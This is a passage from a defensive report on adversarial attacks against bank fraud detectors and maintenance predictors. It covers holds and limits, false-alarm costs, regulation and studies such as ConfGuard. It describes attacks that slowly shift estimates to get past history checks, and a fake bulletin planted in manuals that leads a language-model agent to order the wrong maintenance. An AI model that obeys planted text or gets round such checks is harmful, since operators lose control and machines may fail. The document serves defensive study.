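Evading the model does less harm if another control can still stop the theft. That control must not depend on the model's score. If a bank asks for extra authentication only when a payment scores above a cut-off, a thief who lowers the score avoids both the alert and the authentication.

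Extra authentication works best against someone who has only a stolen card number or password. It works less well against phishing that also captures the one-time code, and against malware that alters a transfer while the customer is making it. A confirmation message on a separate device helps if it shows the real recipient and amount and the customer reads it. The face-check frauds in Shanghai and Nanjing show that stronger identity checks can also fail.

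A hold on payments to new recipients relies on a fact that the thief has trouble changing, since the money must go to an account that somebody can collect it from. The hold must cover more than the first payment, because a recipient stops being new once one transfer gets through. A bank could instead limit the total that a customer sends to all recipients added in the past week. With a limit of €1,000, even a thief with full knowledge of the model could take no more than that from each account in that week. In the largest black-box test of the 2020 study, the thief took about €25,300 per victim before the random forest's first alert.

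A longer hold can stop more frauds. If victims and staff discovered fraudulent transfers as quickly as investigators blocked cards in Nguyen and colleagues' data, a 24-hour hold would save the money in about 30% of cases. Messaging customers about pending transfers might raise that share, because they wouldn't have to wait for a statement. Holds also inconvenience people paying a builder or a deposit on a flat, so the bank needs a way to release urgent payments, and thieves will try to use it.

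Attackers cannot poison fixed rules through retraining or follow their gradient, and the rules are easy to explain and test. But criminals can learn a rule that never changes and work around it. In the US, for example, some people split cash deposits to stay below the published reporting limit. Rules therefore work best when knowing them does not help much. A cap on total losses limits even a thief who knows the exact figure, but a thief who knows that a rule flags only transfers above €5,000 can send €4,999.

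Human reviewers can notice things that the model's inputs leave out, such as a customer who sounds coached on the phone. However, they usually see only the highest-scoring payments, so they rarely see a payment whose score an attacker has managed to lower. Reviewing a small random sample of accepted payments closes part of this gap. It finds few frauds (about two in 1,000 reviews if 0.2% of accepted payments are fraudulent), but it gives the bank labels that do not depend on the model's decisions.

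There is less experimental evidence for these controls than for changes to the model. None of the Milan or Brussels experiments compared losses from an optimised attack with and without holds, limits or extra authentication. A bank can test this itself by running the same simulated attack on its past data with each control switched on in turn, and recording the money saved and the number of legitimate payments delayed.

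### What extra false alarms cost

The Milan group's training on imitation frauds is the best-measured example of the trade-off. Paladini and colleagues found that it raised false positives by 13.37% to 82.72%, depending on the detector. A bank with 10,000 false alarms a month would have 11,337 to 18,272 instead.

The extra false alarms are worth accepting only if the defence prevents large enough losses. The table uses the study's average losses for a black-box attacker and assumes that the bank faces one such campaign, against 30 customers, every two months. The break-even cost of an extra false alarm is the money saved over those two months divided by the number of extra false alarms in the same period. If each one costs more than that, the defence loses money.

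| Detector | Losses avoided per campaign | Break-even cost per alarm, smallest rise | Break-even cost per alarm, largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active learning | €3,400 | €1.25 | €0.20 |
| Random forest | €50,900 | €19 | €3.10 |
| Neural network | €153,000 | €57 | €9.20 |
| XGBoost | €185,300 | €69 | €11.20 |
| Logistic regression | €193,500 | €72 | €11.70 |
| Support vector machine | €265,800 | €99 | €16.10 |

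If each false alarm costs €10 in staff time and trouble for the customer, the extra alarms cost between €13,370 and €82,720 a month. The defence then pays for itself for the detectors in the last three rows, however much false alarms rise within this range, but never for active learning. For the random forest and the neural network, it depends on the number of extra alarms. If such a campaign happens once a year instead of every two months, every break-even figure falls to a sixth of its value, and the defence is worthwhile only for the last three detectors, when the rise in false alarms is near the low end of the range.

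The €10 is invented, and a bank should replace it with its own figure. An automatic message asking the customer to confirm a payment may cost a few cents, while a telephone call from an analyst costs much more. The cost of inconveniencing customers is harder to estimate, because a customer who gives up on a purchase or moves to another bank does not appear in the review budget. Lunghi and colleagues warn that people may stop trusting online payments if fraud is common, and that cumbersome checks could make such payments unattractive.

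Many banks cannot simply pay for more reviews, so extra false alarms take staff time away from real frauds. In the study, 19.7% of XGBoost's alerts before the defence were frauds, or about 2,460 frauds for every 10,000 false alarms. If staff can check 5,000 of these alerts in random order, they find about 990 frauds. If false alarms rise to 18,272 and the alerts include no additional frauds, the same staff find only about 590. Sorting alerts by score or by the money at risk reduces the damage. A test of any defence should therefore also hold the number of alerts fixed and count the frauds caught before and after.

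The choice of cut-off affects all these figures. A payment is worth flagging when its probability of fraud exceeds

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed fraud)

If a false alarm costs €10 and a missed fraud €490, the cheapest cut-off is a 2% probability of fraud. Baviskar's paper prints the formula with the cost of a missed fraud as the numerator, which would give 98% and let nearly every fraud through, but the software it describes searches for the cheapest cut-off directly. Paladini and colleagues weighted each missed fraud by the ratio of genuine payments to frauds, roughly 100 to 1, rather than by a bank's costs, and so chose detectors that raise many false alarms. A bank that considers missed frauds less expensive would start with fewer alarms, and the defence could give it different results.

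### What the rules require

As of October 2026, the US guidance on model risk, the EU's AI Act and the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act do not specifically require a bank to test its fraud model with adversarial attacks.

On 17 April 2026, US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, SR 11-7, and their 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering. The replacement, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It contains no enforceable standards. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act against violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. Baviskar's study still refers to SR 11-7, so a bank that copies the study's reporting format should update the reference.

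The new guidance covers fraud detectors that use boosted trees or neural networks. It excludes fixed rules and generative AI, although banks remain responsible for controlling them. The guidance recommends testing models on data from other samples and periods, comparing their outputs with real outcomes, and monitoring them in use. It also recommends "effective challenge", critical review by independent experts with enough standing to get changes made. Adversarial testing would fit within effective challenge, but the guidance does not mention it.

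Comparing outputs with outcomes cannot replace an adversarial test, because an undetected fraud is recorded as a correct decision. The same recommendations apply to models from outside suppliers, but a bank may never see their code, so a black-box test may be the only practical kind. According to *Model Risk Management* (2026), a notice from the OCC, which regulates national banks, the agencies also planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, so the guidance may develop further.

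The EU AI Act places stricter duties on systems on its high-risk list. According to slides from the Bank of Finland, the list includes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores, except those used to detect financial fraud. Mondaq's *High Risk AI in Financial Services*, a law-firm article, explains that the exception applies when fraud detection is the system's main intended purpose. Systems for detecting money laundering also normally stay off the list unless their purpose is tied to credit assessment.

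The intended purpose matters more than the technique. According to William Fry's article, the main evidence of that purpose is what the provider states in its instructions, technical documents and advertising. If one function of a system with a broad purpose is on the list, the whole system counts as high-risk. A supplier that sells a single score for both fraud checks and lending decisions should therefore not assume that the exception covers that score.

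The Act's article on accuracy and cybersecurity requires high-risk systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent and detect data poisoning and inputs designed to make a model err. These requirements do not apply yet, and the article does not prescribe a particular test. Once they apply, a lender will have to consider them for its credit model but not for its fraud detector, which is exempt even though it has more determined attackers.

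The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks and most other financial firms since January 2025. It covers fraud systems regardless of the AI Act's exception. Firms must test the computer systems behind their critical or important functions at least once a year. The law lists vulnerability scans, source-code reviews and penetration tests among its examples. Authorities also select larger or more important firms that must carry out threat-led penetration testing at least every three years, in which testers imitate real attackers' methods against live systems.

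A threat-led test could include an attempt to get altered payments past the fraud model, if the bank's threat intelligence points to attackers who do this. But a test could also satisfy the law without touching the model, for instance if the testers break into the network and reach the payment system with an administrator's password. A bank that wants to know how its detector performs against altered payments has to include them in the test plan. It should also keep a list of the test payments and remove or correctly label them before the next retraining, so that they do not poison the model.

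## Protecting a maintenance predictor

Most published defences for maintenance predictors harden the model itself. The reported gains are large, but nearly all the tests use attacks that were not adapted to the defence. A plant can also check each estimate before anyone acts on it and limit the harm a wrong estimate does.

### Training on altered readings

In *RobustPdM*, the group behind the gradient attacks on NASA's engines later compared two defences, ordinary adversarial training and a variant they call approximate adversarial training (Kundu, Siddique and colleagues, 2023). Both begin by generating altered readings with FGSM, BIM, PGD and a version of PGD that restarts from several random points. The variant then averages the gradient over all batches of altered records before each update. It also sorts the network's weights into groups and replaces each group with values from a fitted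 quadratic curve. This introduces a small error into every weight, which Kundu and colleagues expect to weaken attacks because an attacker may not know about the errors.

The strongest attack increased the undefended GRU's error by more than 30 cycles. It increased the error by 1.26 cycles after ordinary adversarial training and by 1.14 after approximate adversarial training. The error without an attack rose slightly, from 5.77 cycles to 5.97 and 5.90 respectively.

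Kundu and colleagues report that their variant of adversarial training makes models up to 54 times more robust, and 11 times more robust than the ordinary method does. The 54 comes from a CNN under BIM, where the variant cut the added error from 20.12 cycles to 0.37. The ordinary method achieved a factor of 43 in the same test, and the 11 appears to be the difference between 54 and 43. It left an error of 0.54 cycles, which is worse than the variant by about ten minutes of flight. A plant could therefore use the ordinary method, which is simpler, and lose very little robustness.

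The results at large budgets suggest that the attacks weren't working properly against the hardened models. At a budget of 1.3, the GRU with approximate training had an error of only 5.65 to 8.05 cycles. The paper plots an example sensor on a scale from 0 to 0.8, so an attacker with that budget could replace any of its readings with any other. If the other sensors have similar scales, no model could estimate remaining life from such data. Under FGSM, the model's error was lower than its reported error without an attack. The researchers may have computed the attacks on the original network and reused them on the hardened one, though they do not say so. They report no test with an adaptive attacker.

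Krishan and colleagues tried a similar remedy on a network that predicts how many days a hard disk has left, using nine years of records from the storage company Backblaze. BIM raised the error from 0.07 days to between 0.13 and 0.36 days, depending on the attack budget. After retraining on records altered with BIM, the error was 0.013 days with or without an attack, so much of the gain probably came from better training in general. The disks in this test had at most five days left, and even the strongest attack added only about seven hours to the error. The result is therefore little help in judging whether an attacker could make a failing disk look healthy for months.

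Krishan and colleagues also hardened the network layer by layer. After each normal training step, a second step disturbed the gradients inside every layer so that the network learned to tolerate errors in its own calculations. With BIM disturbances of random size, the error under attack fell to between 0.04 and 0.08 days. With FGSM disturbances, the weakest attack did slightly more damage to the hardened networks than to the undefended one. Here too, the attacker knew the model but did not adapt to the defence.

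### Noise, erased readings and a different kind of classifier

Adding random noise to the training data takes less computation than running attacks during training, but it can backfire. *Overcoming Adversarial Perturbations in Data-driven Prognostics Through Semantic Structural Context-driven Deep Learning*, a 2020 conference paper by Zhou, Canady and colleagues, tested it on NASA's engine data alongside a defence that erases readings at random.

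The erasing defence works in four steps:

1. Set some of the readings to zero at random. The base rate is 40% in the results below.
2. Fill the gaps with an autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct normal readings.
3. Estimate the remaining life from the reconstructed readings.
4. Repeat this ten times and average five of the ten estimates. If attacks on this model tend to raise the estimate, use the five lowest.

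The "structural context" in the title is a map of which sensors sit in the same part of the engine. An attack is likely to push related sensors in the same direction, so the software erases closely related readings more often than others. The table gives the average error, in cycles, under a PGD attack designed to raise the estimate. The attack budgets are shares of each sensor's range.

| Defence | No attack | Budget of 2% | Budget of 10% |
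|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4 | 45.9 | 75.3 |
| Training with noise | 16.6 | 74.1 | 127.9 |
| Erasing with structural context | 19.1 | 20.3 | 50.1 |
| Both | 20.7 | 22.6 | 36.4 |

Noise alone made the model less accurate and much easier to attack. Combining noise with erasure halved the error under the stronger attack, but raised the error on ordinary data by more than 50%. An operator would have to accept that loss of accuracy on every estimate. Using the lowest estimates also tends to bring repairs forward, which is safer than delaying them but wastes some of each part's life.

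Zhou and colleagues assume that the attacker knows both the predictor and the defence, but they do not describe an attack optimised against the random erasures. They cite *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, a 2018 paper by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, in support of random defences, but that paper is better known for showing that adaptive attacks can defeat several of them.

*RES-HD* (Gungor, Rosing and Aksanli, 2022) replaces the usual neural network with hyperdimensional computing. Its model classifies bearing faults and does not predict remaining life. The model uses random projections to turn each window of vibration readings into a list of 10,000 numbers, then adds up the lists for each fault to make one typical list per class. To classify a new window, it picks the class whose list points in the most similar direction. When it gets a training example wrong, it adds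 that example's list to the correct class's list and subtracts it from the list of the class it chose.

Gungor and colleagues divided each model's accuracy before an attack by its accuracy afterwards, so a lower ratio means a smaller loss. Their model averaged 1.24 and 1.30 on two sets of bearing data, while the GRU, the most robust of the neural networks, averaged 1.42 on both. Their model also trained 23 times faster than the GRU. The headline gain of 67.5% is a maximum, from a comparison with a much weaker network at one training size. The average gain over the GRU was 8% to 11%.

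A poor classifier can score better on this ratio than an accurate one. A fall from 50% accuracy to 45% gives 1.11, while a fall from 99% to 80% gives 1.24. The paper's tables do not give accuracy without an attack, so a plant would have to measure for itself how much the defence lowers it. The attacker's surrogate model was a CNN, which favours targets that work differently from a CNN. The random projections use smooth functions, so an attacker who knew them could follow their gradient, but the researchers did not test this.

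### What happens when the attacker knows the defence

*ConfGuard* tested two ordinary defences against an adaptive attacker on NASA's engines. Without any defence, a universal perturbation triggered immediate maintenance in 70.2% of healthy cases. Adversarial training cut this to 3.7%, and a detector that measures how far the readings lie from normal data cut it to zero. When the attacker redesigned the attack around each defence, the rates rose to 48.5% and 50.4% respectively.

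Adversarial training also raised the error without an attack from 13.5 cycles to 14.1. This increase is modest, and the training still stops an attacker who has only a ready-made perturbation. But the 3.7% figure would badly mislead a plant that expects a capable intruder.

### The conformal interval

ConfGuard, the system for maintenance agents based on language models, checks the predictor's output without changing the predictor. This check needs only a series of predictions, so a plant without a language model could use it too.

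An estimate of 70 cycles is more useful with a range of likely errors around it. A conformal interval gets that range from the model's past errors. Take n cases that the model did not train on and whose true remaining life is known, and calculate the size of each error. For a chosen error rate α, let

q = the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest error

interval = [f(x) − q, f(x) + q]

where f(x) is the new estimate and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With 99 past cases and α = 0.1, q is the 90th smallest error. The interval then contains the true value at least 90% of the time on average, provided that the new case is of the same kind as the past ones.

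On FD001, the simplest of NASA's datasets, q was 27.9 cycles, so each interval was about 56 cycles wide. The 90% figure assumes that new readings are like the past cases, and an attack breaks that assumption by altering the readings. ConfGuard therefore looks for estimates that could not follow from the machine's recent history, rather than treating the interval as a guarantee.

### Why remaining life can only count down

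Suppose an engine will fail at cycle T. At cycle t it has T − t cycles left. Models trained on NASA's data usually cap this number, here at 125, because the readings of a healthy engine contain little information about a distant failure. The capped remaining life is

y(t) = min(125, T − t)

T − t falls by exactly one each cycle. While it is above 125, y stays at 125. After that, y also falls by one each cycle. Capped remaining life therefore never rises and never falls by more than one per cycle.

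The model's estimates are not this regular, so the check needs some tolerance. ConfGuard keeps the last 30 estimates it accepted and calculates what each implies now. For example, an estimate of 80 from ten cycles ago implies 70 now. It uses the median of these values as its reference, with an allowance for engines that may still be at the cap. If a new estimate differs from the reference by more than the tolerance, ConfGuard rejects it, leaves it out of the history and refers the decision to a person.

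A fixed range check is much weaker. Suppose it only tests whether the interval stays roughly between 0 and 125 cycles. An engine with an estimate of 24 has an interval from −3.9 to 51.9, which extends below zero. If an intruder raises the estimate to 89, the interval becomes 61.1 to 116.9, which lies entirely within the range, so the false estimate looks more normal than the true one. ConfGuard's policy allows "no action" when the whole interval lies above 60, so the failing engine stays in service. A check against the engine's history would detect the jump of 65 cycles.

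The rule assumes that T does not change, but a bird strike or a sudden crack can shorten an engine's life at once. A correct estimate should then fall by many cycles. The check would treat this drop as suspicious and pass it to a person, who has to review it quickly. A repair can extend the engine's life, so the plant must restart the history after each one, using a repair record that an intruder cannot forge.

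### Results against a single attempt

The next table gives ConfGuard's results as "reach". This is the share of cases in which an attacker who knows the thresholds could cause the wrong decision in one attempt without triggering the check. Suppression figures cover machines close to failure, and false-alarm figures cover healthy ones. FD004 adds more operating conditions and another kind of fault. MetroPT-3 contains real data from an air-production unit of the Porto metro.

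| Data | Suppression, fixed range | Suppression, history check | False alarm, fixed range | False alarm, history check | Clean cases sent to a person by history check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FD001 | 15.1% | 0% | 52.9% | 4.6% | 2.7% |
| FD004 | 80.8% | 9.9% | 22.1% | 3.8% | 3.0% |
| MetroPT-3 | 50.0% | 18.3% | 99.8% | 10.4% | 7.5% |

The last column shows how often the check sends clean cases for review. At the FD001 rate, a plant that assesses 200 machines once a day would review five or six clean cases daily. The operator can choose the expected share of clean cases flagged in advance, and the developers chose 5%. This target requires at least 19 clean histories from machines similar to those in service, and a 1% target requires at least 99. The metro data included only two failures, too few to set the threshold this way, and the result missed the target. Many plants have too few similar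 machines to use this method.

The check also works less well when the predictor's estimates are noisy, because the tolerance has to be wider to allow for ordinary variation. In simulations with noisy estimates, a false-alarm attack could still affect 28.5% of healthy cases.

### Attacks that get through

The FD001 figures of 0% and 4.6% assume a clean history. An attacker who shifts the estimate gradually over many cycles can get false values accepted, which then become part of the reference. This attacker could still trigger a false alarm in 63.8% of healthy cases with a history of 30 estimates, and in more than 80% with a history of five or ten. These last two figures are upper limits, because the developers gave the attacker more freedom than a real one would have.

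Persistent suppression succeeded in 22.1% of cases whether or not the check was running. It didn't succeed more often because altered readings could typically raise the predictor's estimate by only 8.8 cycles, although they could lower it by 67. Zhou and colleagues used data from the same simulator but found that their own network was easier to push upwards, so a plant has to measure which direction is easier on its own model.

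The developers also tried a reference that changes only when a person inspects the machine. The reach of the gradual false-alarm attack fell from 63.8% to 48.0% with an inspection every 25 cycles. It was 65.5% with an inspection every 50 cycles, because the reference was too old to be useful.

An attacker can instead try to trigger the check as often as possible. In one test, this sent 96.1% of decisions to a person. No wrong work order went out, but the maintenance planners had to do nearly all the work themselves. ConfGuard has no defence against this, although so many referrals would be easy to notice.

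### A false bulletin in the manuals

To guard against misleading documents, a second check in ConfGuard compares the agent's work order with a fixed policy based on the interval. The policy's possible outcomes are to maintain now, inspect, or take no action.

In the developers' worked example, the model estimates that an engine has 70 cycles left, with an interval from 42.1 to 97.9. Somebody has planted a passage in the manuals, presented as a quotation from a manufacturer's bulletin, that calls for immediate replacement. The agent accepts the passage and orders immediate maintenance, even though it correctly reports the estimate of 70 cycles.

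The policy requires an inspection here because the interval's lower end is below 60 but the interval is not low enough for immediate maintenance. ConfGuard rejects the order because it does not match the policy, even though a check on the number alone would pass it, since 70 lies inside the interval. The agent then gets one more attempt with a restricted choice of actions, and if that also fails, a person takes over.

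The published policy appears to contain a mistake, though it does not affect this example. The policy orders immediate maintenance when the upper end of the interval is below 25. With a half-width of 27.9, the estimate would have to be below −2.9 cycles, and the other check would send such an estimate to a person anyway. A calculation elsewhere in the paper fits a policy that uses the lower end instead. Anyone adopting the method should first settle which end to use, because the two versions would order repairs at very different times.

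The developers tested the complete system with Qwen3-14B, an openly available language model. Planted passages changed the urgency of the work order in 39% of cases without a defence, 29% with a defensive prompt, and none with the second check. The check's design guarantees this last result, because it rejects any order whose urgency differs from the policy. A plant could get much the same protection by never letting the language model choose the urgency.

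The policy does not cover part numbers, technicians' qualifications or schedules. Passages that corrupted these details succeeded in 16% of cases with ConfGuard and 18% with the defensive prompt alone. Adding a monitor that tracks which details came from retrieved documents cut the success rate to zero, but sent 24% of those cases to a person.

The second check can also make a sensor attack worse. False readings produce a false interval, and the policy then forces the agent to make the wrong decision. The sensor attack succeeded in 88% of cases with only the second check, 54% with the defensive prompt and 12% with both checks.

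The developers assumed costs of $45 for each human review, $200 for an unnecessary repair and $50,000 for a missed failure. Without an attack, the complete system cost $6.90 per decision. When sensors and documents were both under attack, it cost $55, compared with $587 for the defensive prompt and $1,065 for the undefended agent. When an attacker hid a failing machine within the tolerance, however, the complete system cost $840 per decision, compared with $174 for the sensor check alone, because the agent's second attempt changed some cautious inspections to "no action". An operator should repeat the calculation with its own costs, since a missed failure may cost far more than $50,000.

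### Measures in the plant

The quality of the sensor readings limits every check on the data. None of the hardening studies compares its defence with better sensors or more inspections, although these may protect a plant more.

**Independent sensors.** A second sensor helps against an intruder only if the intruder cannot reach it by the same route. Two thermometers on one gateway protect against a broken thermometer but not against someone who controls the gateway. In the compressor example, the plant could run the earlier check between sensors by using the six sensors on a separate network to predict the readings of the other four. A handheld vibration meter is also independent, and adds little work if staff take a reading on their normal rounds.

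**Authenticated readings.** A sensor can attach a short code that it calculates from the reading, a counter and a secret key. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the reading if the codes differ. The counter lets the receiver detect replayed readings. This stops tampering between the sensor and the receiver. However, the code shows only which device sent the reading, so it does not protect against physical interference with the sensor or an intruder who controls a device that holds the key. Many older sensors send a plain electrical signal and cannot attach a code.

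**Network separation.** The advisories on machine monitors show that monitoring equipment can have serious login flaws, so it should not be reachable from the office network or the internet. If the predictor runs in the cloud, a one-way link can send readings out without letting commands back in. The safety shutdown system needs its own sensors and network. Separation protects less against a visiting technician with an infected laptop. The plant also still needs to control who can edit manuals and repair records.

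Inspections on fixed dates limit how long a suppression attack can hide wear. Suppose a bearing fault becomes detectable 60 days before failure, and an inspector finds such a fault 80% of the time. Inspections every 30 days give two chances to find it, and if these are independent, both miss it in 4% of cases. Inspections every 60 days give one chance, which misses it in 20% of cases. The inspector should use instruments that don't depend on the monitoring system, and should not see the model's estimate first.

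**Limits on automatic action.** The simplest protection against suppression is to let the model bring a repair forward but never postpone it past a fixed date. A successful attack then returns the plant to its old maintenance schedule, which is much safer than running a part until it breaks. The plant gives up some savings because it replaces some parts that could have lasted longer. To guard against false alarms, the plant can require a quick physical check before stopping a machine and limit how many expensive parts the system may order without approval. It must be able to stop the machine without that check when waiting would be dangerous.

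A plant can compare these measures by simulating an attack on old data with one measure in place at a time. For each, it should count the days of warning lost to suppressed alarms and the unnecessary stoppages that false alarms cause.

### What standards and laws ask for

The main industrial security standards and laws cover networks, devices and machines, but they do not prescribe testing maintenance predictors on altered readings.

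IEC 62443 is an international series of standards for industrial control systems. Plant owners who follow it divide their equipment into zones with similar security needs and control the connections between them. They give each zone a target security level, from 1 for protection against accidental or casual misuse to 4 for protection against skilled attackers with extensive resources. Other parts cover companies that install systems or make components. The series is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. For a maintenance predictor, it is most useful for deciding which zone each sensor, gateway and data store belongs to.

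The US equivalent for many engineers is NIST SP 800-82, a guide to securing operational technology, meaning the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The current version, revision 3, dates from September 2023. It recommends separating plant networks from office networks, restricting remote access, monitoring for intrusions and planning for recovery. The guide is voluntary for private plants.

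In December 2025, CISA, its Australian counterpart ASD's ACSC and agencies from five other countries issued guidance specifically on AI, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). According to CDO Magazine's *CISA Unveils 4 Principles for the Secure Integration of AI* (2025), the first of the four principles is to understand the particular risks AI brings to operational technology. CISA and ASD's ACSC give as examples process models that drift over time and ways of bypassing safety processes. Drift matters for security as well as accuracy, because operators who expect it may overlook an attacker who slowly shifts the model's estimates.

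The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, is due to replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It requires manufacturers to protect safety-relevant hardware, software and data against accidental or deliberate corruption. Control systems must also withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard. These duties could cover a predictor that forms part of a machine's safety functions, but may not cover a separate service that only advises maintenance staff, even if staff rely on it heavily.

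The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, which include many connected sensors and gateways. Under the text adopted in 2024, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents since 11 September 2026, with a first warning due within 24 hours. The main requirements apply from 11 December 2027, when manufacturers will have to design products securely, protect data integrity and supply security updates during a stated support period. Factory equipment often lasts far longer than its support period, so a plant should ask how long that period is before buying.

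A buyer who wants evidence about the predictor itself has to require it in the contract. The contract can use the earlier checklist for test reports as the specification, and should add the number of missed alerts the buyer will accept. It should also require the supplier to repeat the tests after each retraining, because a new version may be more vulnerable to attack than the one the buyer approved.
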